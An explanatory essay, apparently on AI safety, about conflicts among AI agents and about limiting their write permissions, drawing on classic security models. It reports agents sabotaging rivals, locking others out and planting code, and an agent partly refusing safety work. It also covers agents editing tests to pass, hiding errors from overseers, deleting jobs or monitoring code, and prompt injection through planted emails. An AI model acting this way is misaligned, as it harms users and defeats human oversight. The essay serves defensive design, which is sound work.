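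Nobody had told the agents to compete, but with every model tested, they soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own. Some shut down rivals' programs, took away rivals' access to the machine or planted malicious code that appeared to belong to another agent.

Anthropic sorted the conflicts by how they ended: by force, when one agent locked the others out; by passivity, when all but one refused to continue; in a truce that every agent accepted; or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or without a settlement. In many of the successful runs, the agents worked out that they had conflicting orders, removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in.

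The 98% measures only how the runs ended, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent won by force before the agents reversed this and agreed to a truce. In several others, the agents held a contest for which language gave the fastest backend. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers then gave up what their own users had asked for. No truce could have satisfied all three users, so the best result was for the agents to stop and ask before any of them sabotaged anything.

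This experiment may not show a system failing without a faulty agent, because the view that agents choose a forbidden course explains the sabotage much better than interference between agents does. But the sabotage came after an innocent conflict, in which each agent was doing its assigned job and believed it was the only one using the machine. A person could have prevented that conflict by assigning the backend to one agent.

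Permissions determined how far the conflict could go. One agent running on Mythos Preview noted that it had full administrator rights and could revoke the others' access, which it thought might harm "real colleagues". To do this job, an agent needs permission to install a new backend, but not to change other users' accounts. Without the second permission, the agents could still have overwritten each other's work for four hours, but it would have been much harder for one to lock the others out.

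In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson expects that as training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, smaller mistakes in their instructions could set off conflicts like this, even among agents that are supposed to cooperate.

### Copies of a model make the same choice

Agents that share a model also tend to collide because they make similar choices. In one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them named a branch "mvp-game-loop". A branch is a separate line of changes in a code repository that lets developers work without disturbing one another. Agents that choose the same branch name lose much of that separation.

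In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. Many requests were presumably repeats, so this ratio exaggerates how much work went undone. Still, the tactic of asking more often makes sense for one agent but fails badly when every agent uses it.

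*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect more cleanly. Each of nine agents could send a job to service A, send it to service B, or wait. A group completed the maximum of eight jobs if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. If all nine chose A, only six jobs got done. If each agent chose at random with the best possible odds, the group would complete only 7.40 jobs on average, because sometimes too many would choose the same service. The researchers then gave the agents random numbers to consider. In two of the models, groups did much better when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one. The agents chose each service about equally often in both cases, so the difference came from whether they all made the same choice at once.

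People seem to vary more than agents do. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared forecast of what other drivers would do pushed agents on the same model in the same direction, even when their earlier experiences in the test differed. People had different and fairly stable habits, which may be why they spread out more evenly over the roads, though the study did not test that explanation separately.

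Anderson concludes more broadly from this similarity that if something in a shared repository or on a popular website makes one agent misbehave, it may do the same to every copy that reads it. Operators may therefore be far too optimistic if they estimate the damage one agent could do and assume the others will carry on as normal, or if they rely on copies of a model to outvote a faulty copy. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test agents did, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. This variation should help more when agents from many companies meet on a public website than when one company starts fifty copies with the same instructions.

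### Two cases inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discloses failures in the company's own safety work. In two of them, agents affected one another through something they shared.

In the first, Anthropic had several agents look for training data that would seem harmless to a monitor but would make a model misbehave. The agents shared a notebook, and a program scored the data they produced. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosure, one agent accepted that this was legitimate research but was uneasy about inventing new ways past safety monitoring. It decided to refine existing methods instead and recorded the decision in the notebook. Other agents read the note and also refined existing methods. The scores still looked normal, and three days passed before someone noticed that progress was slow and opened the notebook.

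Anthropic treated this as a partial refusal to do safety work. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi asks whether anyone should want a model to help with such a task without hesitation, and blames a poor process more than a misaligned model. Either way, one entry in a shared notebook changed the work of a whole group. Restricting write access would have been a poor remedy, because the agents were supposed to write in the notebook. Staff could have caught the change sooner by reading the notebook.

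The second case was a more ordinary collision. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the new agents ran without permission checks or monitoring. thezvi reports that an agent then deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident, which led staff to discover it and shut it down. Anthropic could not establish exactly what the agent had intended because logs were missing. An agent that manages its own jobs needs permission to delete only those jobs.

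### Problems that belong to nobody

Agents can also fail together by leaving something undone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same programming tasks. In each team, a manager divided the job into eight parts, one for each coder. All nine ran on the same model and shared a workspace.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between exceeding the budget and letting more patients die. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them and discharging everyone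 else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Teams wrote programs that caught fewer sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the share caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A safety test of a single agent is therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same agents will behave, and so is a test of a team on a different task.

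Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to attempt a repair when they did discover it. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Once the researchers allowed for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. The explanation worked much less well for the news task. It also depends on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts, and the study covers only Claude models.

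Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification before dividing up the work and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This is a problem for proposals that rely only on restricting writes, because the manager had already divided the program into parts with one owner each, and the remedy let one of the coders change all of them.

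### Agents that serve different people

Srinivasan's agents had a common goal, but agents that share a calendar or a budget may work for people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested such cases in 77 scenarios, comparing a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives results for teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could communicate with each other.

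| Shared resource | Coordinator | One agent per user | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% of the best achievable value | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% of the best achievable value | 81% | Telling the agents the order of priority |
| Calendar of a fully booked clinic | 84% of urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 71% | Firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day |
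| Group food order or travel booking | Met a particular user's request about twice as often | About half the coordinator's rate | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

In the computing-budget scenarios, many of the separate agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. Agents on the GPT and Qwen models also cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a measure of the group's total output can reward an agent for stopping someone else's work.

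In the group orders and bookings, at least one agent made an edit that went against a user's explicit request, such as removing a dish from the order, in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. Each agent represented only one person but had write access to the whole shared order. Paliskara and colleagues could not establish that these edits caused the teams' lower scores.

### One writer for each resource

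The obvious remedy is to let only one agent write to each resource, so that agents can't overwrite each other's changes. The other agents can read the resource and send the writer their requests.

Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, made an influential case for a similar view in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). Yan argued that every action an agent takes involves unstated decisions, so agents that work in parallel make decisions that don't fit together. If one agent draws the background for a game and another draws the bird that flies across it, both may do competent work in styles that clash. Yan recommended a single agent working through the whole task in sequence.

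Some agents have developed a form of file ownership without being told to. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, where they depended on one another's files far more than agents that hunt for software flaws side by side. Agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files and often proposed conflicting changes. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes and completed few of them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely by staying out of each other's files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared files a good deal and still got most changes accepted, so better models may eventually need less separation. All the games were bad, so avoiding conflicts was not enough to produce good work.

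Paliskara's experiments give the single-writer rule mixed support. In the computing-budget scenarios, Claude teams did better when only a lead agent could change jobs. But they also did better when the lead could only give advice, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having an agent set priorities. For group orders and bookings, the researchers reran cases in which teams had failed. With Opus 5, 47% of these succeeded when only a lead could check out, hardly more than the 46% that succeeded when the teams just tried again. When checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded.

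A single writer can still act on old information, which is probably why the rule did so little here. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent a message with the user's request, but in a third to a half of runs it checked out before reading that message. Much like a database's version check, the block on checkout refuses a write from an agent that has not seen the latest changes.

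Concentrating write access also brings back the confused deputy problem. If every agent sends its requests to one writer, an attacker who hijacks any agent can try to get the writer to make a harmful change. Besides ordering the requests, the writer has to check which agent sent each one and what that agent is allowed to change.

The rule is hardest to apply when nobody designed the group. Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents from different users on a shared system don't always have a lead, and no user can appoint a writer for everyone else's agents. The system's owner can appoint one, or at least make the system reject writes based on old versions, regardless of which company's agent sends them.

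## How each threat model leads to a limit on writing

Giving each resource a single writer protects mainly against clashes between writers. An owner who expects honest mistakes, emails planted to mislead an agent, or deliberate rule-breaking will want to remove other permissions. Most of these limits come from ideas that computer scientists published between 1975 and 1987, when many people shared one large machine and needed to protect their files from each other's programs. The ideas suit agents fairly well, but some assume that somebody can check a program thoroughly before trusting it.

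### Least privilege and the size of a loss

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gave the classic statement of least privilege, the principle that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. They thought its main benefit was limiting the damage from accidents or errors, so engineers who blame excessive permissions for most rogue agents are using the principle much as Saltzer and Schroeder intended. Least privilege also makes investigations easier. If customer records vanish and only one of a company's thirty agents can delete them, staff can check that agent first.

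A simple bound shows how much the principle can save. Suppose an agent does N tasks a month, each task has a chance p of including a harmful write, and the agent's permissions give it a blast radius of B, the most damage it can do. On average N × p tasks go wrong each month, and none of them can cost more than B, so:

expected loss per month ≤ N × p × B

In an invented example, an agent does 10,000 tasks a month and makes a harmful write in one task out of 50,000. That averages 0.2 harmful writes a month, or one every five months. If the agent's token lets it destroy up to $500,000 worth of data, the expected loss is at most $100,000 a month. If the company replaces that token with one that lets the agent destroy only $2,000 worth, the maximum expected loss falls to $400 a month.

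To achieve the same reduction, a better model would have to make harmful writes 250 times rarer, or one in 12.5 million tasks. The company could hardly confirm such a rate, and checking what a token can do is much quicker. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the company would need about 37.5 million tasks in a row without a harmful write to be 95% confident of the rate, which would take over 300 years at 10,000 tasks a month.

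The bound is an average, so the loss in a single month can be much larger. With the powerful token, most months would cost nothing, but an occasional month could cost $500,000. A small company might survive losing $100,000 a month for a while but not losing $500,000 at once, which is another reason to reduce B before p.

An operator can also easily set B too low. If each refund is limited to $2,000 but the agent can issue a hundred refunds before anyone notices, the blast radius is up to $200,000. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests a useful measure, the maximum completed effect, which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before it needs another independent decision. To keep that effect small, an operator has to limit the number or total value of the agent's actions as well as the size of each one.

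### Keeping untrusted data out of trusted data

Least privilege limits what each program can change, but a program with exactly the right permissions can still do harm if it acts on bad data. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE study for the US Air Force, addressed this problem. Military computers already had rules to keep secrets from people without clearance, and Biba wanted rules against sabotage. He gave the example of a database of transport routes between US states. Many unimportant programs need to read it, but the armed forces would depend on it in an emergency, so very few people should be able to change it. A single secrecy label cannot let everyone read the data while restricting who can change it.

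Biba therefore gave every program and every piece of data a separate integrity level. For data, the level depends on how much damage a malicious change could do. For programs, it depends on how far the organisation trusts the user and on what the program needs to do. His strict policy has two main rules:

- A program may read only data at its own level or above.
- A program may write only data at its own level or below.

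Suppose a program reads item X and writes item Y, and let I stand for the integrity level. The rules require I(Y) ≤ I(program) ≤ I(X), so Y can never rank above X. If another program reads Y and writes Z, Z cannot rank above Y. A chain of programs, however long, therefore cannot use less trusted data to alter or compute more trusted data.

Under the strict policy, an agent whose level is high enough to move money could not read a customer's email. Biba also described a looser policy, the low-water mark, in which a program may read anything but its level falls to that of the least trusted item it has read. An agent could start a session with permission to issue refunds and lose it on opening the first email. Biba thought this awkward because a program could lock itself out of data it needed and would recover only when somebody restarted it. Restarting is a smaller problem for agents, since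 an operator can easily start a new session with none of the old text. But any notes the agent saved would have to keep their low level, or the planted text could return through its memory.

Biba's ring policy is looser still, because it lets a program read anything and restricts only what it can write. According to teaching slides from Purdue University, this policy assumes that programs process their inputs correctly. NCSC's argument about prompt injection implies that no current language model meets that condition. Yet a company that carefully restricts an agent's write permissions but lets it read anything ends up with something close to the ring policy.

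None of the three policies protects against a faulty trusted program. The MITRE report assumes that program verification has first established that the program behaves properly. Nobody can yet verify a language model in this way. An agent with a high integrity level could misread a table's name, or decide to break a rule, without violating any of Biba's policies.

### Checked procedures and split duties

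David Clark and David Wilson argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about secrets, and that accountants already had good methods for preventing both.

One method is to let people change important data only through procedures that somebody has checked. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, every payment appears in two accounts that have to balance, so a clerk who alters only one creates a visible error. The other method is to split duties. The employee who orders goods should not also confirm that they arrived and pay for them, because a dishonest employee who did all three could pay for goods that never existed.

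Clark and Wilson also required any procedure that accepts outside information to either turn it into valid data or reject it. This makes their approach more practical for agents than Biba's strict policy, because an untrusted email can lead to a trusted change if its contents pass a check. A refund procedure could check that the order exists, has been paid for and has not already been refunded, and that the amount is no more than the price. The agent would supply only an order number and an amount. The procedure would reject an invalid refund whether the agent was mistaken, hijacked or disobedient.

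It would still accept a false claim that looked like a true one. If a customer lies about a broken lamp, the order and the price are genuine and the refund goes through, as it might with a human clerk. The designer also has to think of the right checks. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep work going. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but a renewal commits the company to a new contract, which is outside the agent's task. A limit on payments would not catch this, but a check that each payment matches an approved invoice probably would.

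Splitting duties between agents helps only if the agents fail in different ways. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended protecting anything important with two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise it. Two copies of the same model provide little of this protection because they are likely to fail in the same way.

### Three agents in one shop

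A list of each agent's own permissions can be misleading. Suppose, for example, that an online shop runs three agents. The last column gives invented figures for the most damage each could do in a day with its own permissions.

| Agent | What it reads | What it writes | Damage by its own permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Customers' emails | Notes on support tickets | $500 in wasted staff time |
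| Billing | Notes on tickets, order records | Refunds of up to $200, at most 20 a day | $4,000 |
| Deployment | Code that staff have approved | New versions of the shop's live software | $500,000 |

The triage agent can only write notes, but the billing agent issues refunds based on those notes. Anyone who controls the triage agent can make it describe a broken lamp that never existed or write a note that contains an instruction to pay. A customer could therefore trigger a refund by planting text in an email, making the billing agent a confused deputy. Through these refunds, the triage agent can cause losses of up to $4,500 a day.

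To work out an agent's real write access, an operator starts with the agent's own permissions and adds those of every agent that reads something it can write. Those agents may have readers of their own, so the operator repeats the step until there are no new agents to add. The MITRE report defines such a chain, which it calls an information transfer path, as a sequence in which each program reads one item and modifies the next. Here the path runs from the email through the triage agent to the note, then through the billing agent to the refund. Under Biba's strict policy the refund could not rank above the email, so a shop that wants trustworthy refunds has to cut the path or put a checked procedure on it.

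An agent's real write access can grow even if nobody changes its permissions. Suppose a developer lets the deployment agent read support tickets so that it can prioritize releasing the fixes customers want most. This only adds permission to read, but it connects customers' emails to the live software and raises the triage agent's real blast radius from $4,500 to $504,500 a day. An operator therefore needs to repeat the calculation whenever any agent gains something new to read.

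If the deployment agent releases the programs that run the other two agents, it can change their instructions or remove their limits. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of risk using an imaginary user called O'Hara. To learn whether O'Hara could get at a file, someone has to check the list of who has access today, and also whether O'Hara can change that list or change who is allowed to change it.

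Any shared store can be a link in the chain, even one not intended for messages, as happened with OpenAI's package cache. Saltzer and Schroeder described every shared mechanism as a potential path for information between users, and recommended as few as possible. For the shop, this might mean giving each agent its own cache and memory unless the agents have a reason to share.

The full chain is a worst case, because the billing agent may well ignore a suspicious note. The shop can also make the chain less dangerous without cutting it, by limiting the triage agent's note to an order number and one of five complaint codes. That leaves no room for a planted instruction, though a hijacked triage agent could still report false complaints.

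The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint guidance that Reed Smith summarised, includes a similar scenario. An organisation with an agent that triages support tickets adds a scheduling component from another company without reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps using permissions that the system checked only at the start, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The guidance recommends checking permissions at every request and putting stronger barriers between agents. Those measures should stop an attacker who tries to break into the billing agent from another agent. They would do much less against a false note, because the billing agent has to read notes to do its work.

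### Which write each threat model removes

The four accounts of what makes an agent go rogue lead the shop's owner to take away different permissions.

| Threat model | What might happen in the shop | Write to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The deployment agent confuses the live order database with a test copy and deletes it | The deployment agent's permission to delete live data, which it does not need for releasing software |
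| Hijack | A customer plants an instruction in an email, and the triage agent copies it into a note | The billing agent's power to issue a refund on the strength of a note alone |
| Self-chosen course | The deployment agent cannot get a release through the safety tests, so it changes the tests | Every agent's permission to change the tests, the approval settings, the logs or its own permissions |
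| Clash | Two copies of the billing agent read the same complaint, and each refunds it | The permission of all but one copy to issue refunds for a given order |

An owner who expected only mistakes might make just the change in the first row. The billing agent could go on trusting notes, since most are accurate, and the deployment agent could keep its access to the tests, since an honest agent might have a good reason to fix a faulty test. But the owner would have no protection against a planted email or an agent determined to finish its task. The four changes are compatible, so an owner who is unsure which threat is most likely can make them all, though some will be more inconvenient than others.

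The loss bound also works differently for each cause. A mistake may typically do far less damage than the blast radius allows, while a hijack is likely to do almost as much as it allows, because the attacker chooses the target. Clashes become more likely as a company adds agents to the same database.

The owner calculates the bound B from the permissions formally granted to the agent. An agent that chooses to do something forbidden may find another credential or get around the software that enforces its limits, and the true blast radius may then be much larger than B. This last threat model therefore gives the strongest reason to protect the limits themselves from the agent, so the third row of the table includes the approval settings and the agent's own permissions.

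### Why limit writing before reading

All of these changes restrict writing, although a hijack begins when an agent reads something. They start with writes partly because agents need to read widely to do good work. A coding agent that can see only one file may break others that depend on it, and a support agent that cannot see a customer's earlier orders will give poor answers. Also, if an agent reads the wrong file by accident, the file is unchanged and usually nothing else happens.

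Limits on outgoing messages also prevent many leaks. If an agent can email only the company's staff, a planted instruction to forward the customer list to a stranger will fail.

An operator who limits only writing will miss some leaks. An agent can reveal a colleague's salary by answering a question from someone who should not know it. Requests for web pages can also carry information out, and few operators think of them as writes. A company may be able to restore a deleted database from a backup, but OpenAI points out that disclosure cannot always be undone. It also points out that requiring approval before an agent sends a message does not help if the data can leave by another permitted route.

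Read access can also lead to bad writes. As the PocketOS deletion showed, an agent that can read credentials has whatever write access they allow. Reading untrusted text may also let an attacker use all the agent's permissions. Biba's strict policy restricts reading for this reason, even though its purpose is to prevent bad writes.

An operator who has limited an agent's writes should therefore look next at whether it can read credentials, personal or secret data that the task doesn't need, and text from outsiders. Wide read access to most other material does little harm.

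### A read-only agent with a separate write step

GitHub has built its Agentic Workflows product around this division. The product lets an agent work on a code repository without supervision, for example to improve documentation or suggest tests. The threat model in GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) is unusually pessimistic. It assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels and misuse the channels it legitimately has. This covers agents that make mistakes, agents that have been hijacked and agents that choose to do something forbidden.

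The agent can read the repository, but it cannot change it. When it wants to make a change, it submits a proposal, which the system holds until the agent has finished and exited. Other software then checks the proposals in several steps:

- It discards any kind of change that the workflow's author did not allow. An author might permit comments, for example, but not new issues.
- It enforces limits on quantity, such as three pull requests per run. A pull request is a proposal to add changes to the code.
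- It removes secrets and unwanted content, such as links, from the text.

A separate job with its own limited permissions then makes the remaining changes. According to GitHub's documentation, this adds one job to each workflow but provides a record of changes and a natural point for any approval a company requires.

The agent also gets no credentials. Even the token for its language model stays in a separate container, which forwards the agent's requests to the model. GitHub calls this a fundamental trade-off between security and usefulness, because coding agents need access to many tools and files that may be on the same machine as secrets.

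This is close to what Clark and Wilson recommended. The agent's proposals are untrusted input, and a fixed procedure decides which may become changes. However, the procedure checks the type, number and wording of the changes more than whether they are correct. A plausible but wrong bug fix would pass, and a person would have to catch it when reviewing the pull request. Holding the changes back could also make some conflicts more likely, because the repository may change after the agent reads it and before its work arrives. Version-control software detects when two agents have edited the same lines, but not when one has renamed a function that the other's new code still calls by its old name.

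### Agents confined to one folder

Many coding tools offer a simpler limit, which lets the agent write only inside the current project's folder. GitHub applies a stricter form inside its workflows. The agent can see most of the machine's disk, so it can use the software installed there, but the disk is read-only except where the agent's job requires writing. GitHub also hides selected parts of the disk behind empty folders.

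This limit is easy to apply and suits most programming work, but its protection depends on how the tool decides which files are inside the permitted folder. Checking each file's true location could have prevented the accidental deletion of 48,000 live files, if they lay outside that folder, while checking only the folder's name might not have.

Confining an agent to a folder also doesn't protect anything on another machine, such as the database that the PocketOS agent deleted. If an agent writes a faulty script in its folder and a developer later runs it, the script has the developer's permissions, which may be much wider than the agent's. The developer then plays the same role as the billing agent in the shop example. A folder limit therefore works best alongside limits on network access and a review of the agent's code before anyone runs it.

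### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta restricts combinations of permissions instead of individual ones. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), inspired partly by Simon Willison's work, lists three properties:

- The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three in one session. An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously and should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

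Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that could be tricked into forwarding its user's private messages. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, by keeping private data away from it, or by letting it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them. Restricting write access is therefore only one option. A research assistant, for instance, can browse the web freely and fill in forms if it runs in a sandbox without the user's private data.

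The rule resembles Biba's low-water mark in that what an agent has already read limits what it may safely do next. Meta also lets an agent change configuration partway through a session. For example, the agent might begin with internet access, then lose its ability to communicate before it starts using internal systems.

The Rule of Two is much weaker against mistakes. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can change production systems and reads only data from trusted sources. It satisfies the rule because it has only two of the properties, but it could still delete a live database by accident. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the threats the rule does not cover, and says the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

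An operator could also follow the rule for each agent and break it for the group. In the shop, the triage agent reads untrusted emails and writes notes, but it needs no private data beyond those emails. The billing agent can access payment records and issue refunds, but it reads only internal notes. Each agent appears to have two properties, and together they have all three. To prevent this, the shop would have to treat any note based on a customer's email as untrusted. Meta's coding agent similarly screens its data by author, but this would work for the shop only if it treated the customer, rather than the triage agent, as the note's author.

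### Advice from OWASP and national agencies

OWASP recommends least privilege together with least agency, which TechRepublic describes as giving agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. The two principles reduce different parts of the loss bound. Least privilege reduces the blast radius, as when the shop lowers its limit on refunds. Least agency reduces how often the agent can go wrong, as when the shop lets the billing agent act only on complaints that staff have passed to it, and not search old orders for people who might deserve a refund. OpenAI's subscription case is a good argument for least agency, because the agent had permission to pay and went wrong by deciding that a renewal was part of the job.

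Auth0, which sells login software, gives examples of tools that break the older principle, such as an email summariser that can also send and delete mail, or a database tool that gives write access to an agent that only runs queries. Removing permissions like these is justified regardless of why agents go rogue, because the agents would do their jobs just as well without them.

The national cybersecurity agencies draw on all four threat models. Their joint guidance recommends giving agents separate roles, such as orchestrator, reader and actuator, with clear boundaries between them. It advises organisations to bar agents from changing their own privileges, issue credentials for important actions only when an agent needs them, and run agents where they cannot write to logs. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has broad write access to company devices. An insider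 asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agent's job did not require deleting logs, so narrower write access would have preserved the evidence.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from several agents and a person for actions with high stakes. The agents' approval may be worth less than it seems if they all run on the same model and read the same notes. The guidance makes a stronger case for requiring human approval before actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records, and for having system designers or operators decide which actions those are, since an agent that could decide this could exempt its own actions.

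The agencies' most restrictive recommendation is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate gave individuals much the same advice after an agent behaved in an unintended way. Judging by the surveys, many companies already go well beyond these limits by letting agents change production systems without a person's approval. In the shop, the triage agent would probably qualify as low-risk only if its notes triggered no automatic action. The billing agent could draft refunds for staff to issue, and the deployment agent could prepare a release but not deploy it.

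## Does it matter whether the agent meant harm?

The shop's owner could make all four changes without learning why a particular agent failed. People who blame most incidents on loose permissions tend to think these changes are enough and that asking what an agent intended is a distraction. Security and alignment researchers tend to disagree, because they expect some agents to work against the limits.

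### Mistakes, bad decisions and malice

Engineers were classifying failures by intent long before anyone built an agent from a language model. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the cause of an error and first separates faults introduced with a malicious objective from those introduced without one. It then divides the non-malicious faults into nondeliberate ones, which are mistakes the person is unaware of making, and deliberate ones, which are intended actions that turn out to be bad decisions. It also separates accidents from incompetence, because some very harmful decisions come from people or organisations that lack the skill for the job.

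A deliberate fault need not be malicious. One of their examples is an operator who knowingly breaks a procedure without realising what damage this could do. The classes describe what people do, so it takes some judgement to apply them to agents:

| Cause | Class of fault | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Non-malicious, nondeliberate | The agent has a false belief about what its action will do |
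| Hijack | Malicious | The attacker intends harm, whatever the agent "intends" |
| Self-chosen course | Usually deliberate but non-malicious | The agent breaks a rule in order to finish its task |
| Clash | Non-malicious, usually nondeliberate | Somebody let two agents write to one record without a version check |

The third row is the least certain. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, so their conduct was deliberate but not obviously malicious. The agent that wrote notes advising its later self to hide errors from an overseer came closer to malice, because the notes served an aim opposed to the operator's.

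An excessive permission also fits the scheme as a "vulnerability", which is Avizienis and colleagues' term for an internal fault that allows an external one to do harm. They observe that a vulnerability can result from a deliberate choice to save money or make a system easier to use. Many of the permissions that companies mean to tighten later come from such choices.

### The case for ignoring motive

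The billing agent's permissions cap the shop's losses from refunds at $4,000 a day, whatever the agent's motive. The owner can also check those permissions before anything goes wrong, which nobody can do with a motive. After a bad write, staff have to withdraw the agent's credentials and stop other agents from using the bad data long before they know why it happened.

This is a good argument for limiting permissions, but motive still matters when using the loss bound, because it affects both the rate of harmful writes and how much the agent can actually reach.

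### Accidents and adversaries

*Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (Schneier, 2001) contrasts reliability with security. A reliable program has to survive random errors and mistakes, which Schneier calls working on "Murphy's computer". Schneier describes the problems of security engineers as "programming Satan's computer", a phrase from Anderson and Roger Needham.

An adversary can choose the target that does the most damage. Suppose an agent can delete any one of 1,000 tables. Losing the payroll table would cost $500,000, and losing any other would cost $1,000. A mistake that deletes a table at random would cost about $1,500 on average, while an attacker would delete the payroll table and cause the full $500,000 loss.

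An agent's past error rate helps predict mistakes but not attacks. It may be nearly as poor at predicting whether an agent will break rules when it gets stuck, since a clean record could just mean that nobody has yet given the agent an impossible task.

Agents that meant harm also differ from those that didn't in what they do after being blocked. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* describes a hypothetical case in which a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will get around the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive measures.

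### Machines that stop and machines that lie

Designers of fault-tolerant systems can quantify this difference. Suppose several machines have to agree on a value, such as the number of lamps in stock, even if one of them fails. If a failed machine simply stops, three machines are enough, because the other two are a majority and can continue. Two machines are too few when messages can be slow, because a machine that receives nothing from the other cannot distinguish a stopped machine from a late message. If each continues alone, their records may diverge.

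If one machine in a group can send false messages, the group needs at least four machines to be sure of reaching agreement. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them may be traitors. They prove that the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. Three generals with one traitor don't meet this condition, because exactly two-thirds are loyal.

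Three generals are too few to cope with one traitor. If a commander orders one lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander said to retreat, the first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying. A third lieutenant provides another report to compare, so the loyal lieutenants can go with the majority. In general, coping with m traitors takes 3m + 1 generals, while coping with m machines that merely stop takes 2m + 1 machines.

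The limit disappears if nobody can forge a message. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* includes a solution with unforgeable written messages that works for any number of generals and traitors. In the example, the lying lieutenant would need a signed order to retreat and could not forge one. This is a reason to have ordinary software carry messages between agents and record who sent them, so that no agent has to trust another's report of what a third agent wrote.

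Neither count helps much when copies of one model fail together, and the experiments on agents that make the same choices suggest they often will. Suppose four agents review each deletion and each is wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together in about one in 1,700 cases. If they always err together, all four will be wrong in one in 100 cases, and nobody will see a warning because the agents will agree.

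### Interrupting a confused agent

Stopping a failing agent does not always require considering its motive. Barbi and colleagues tried this with a game in which agents pool information to identify one culprit among a group of suspects. In one version, an agent knows what the culprit looks like and its partner knows what all the suspects look like. In the other, every agent can see the suspects but has only a few facts about the culprit, and any agent can end the game for the whole group by making an accusation.

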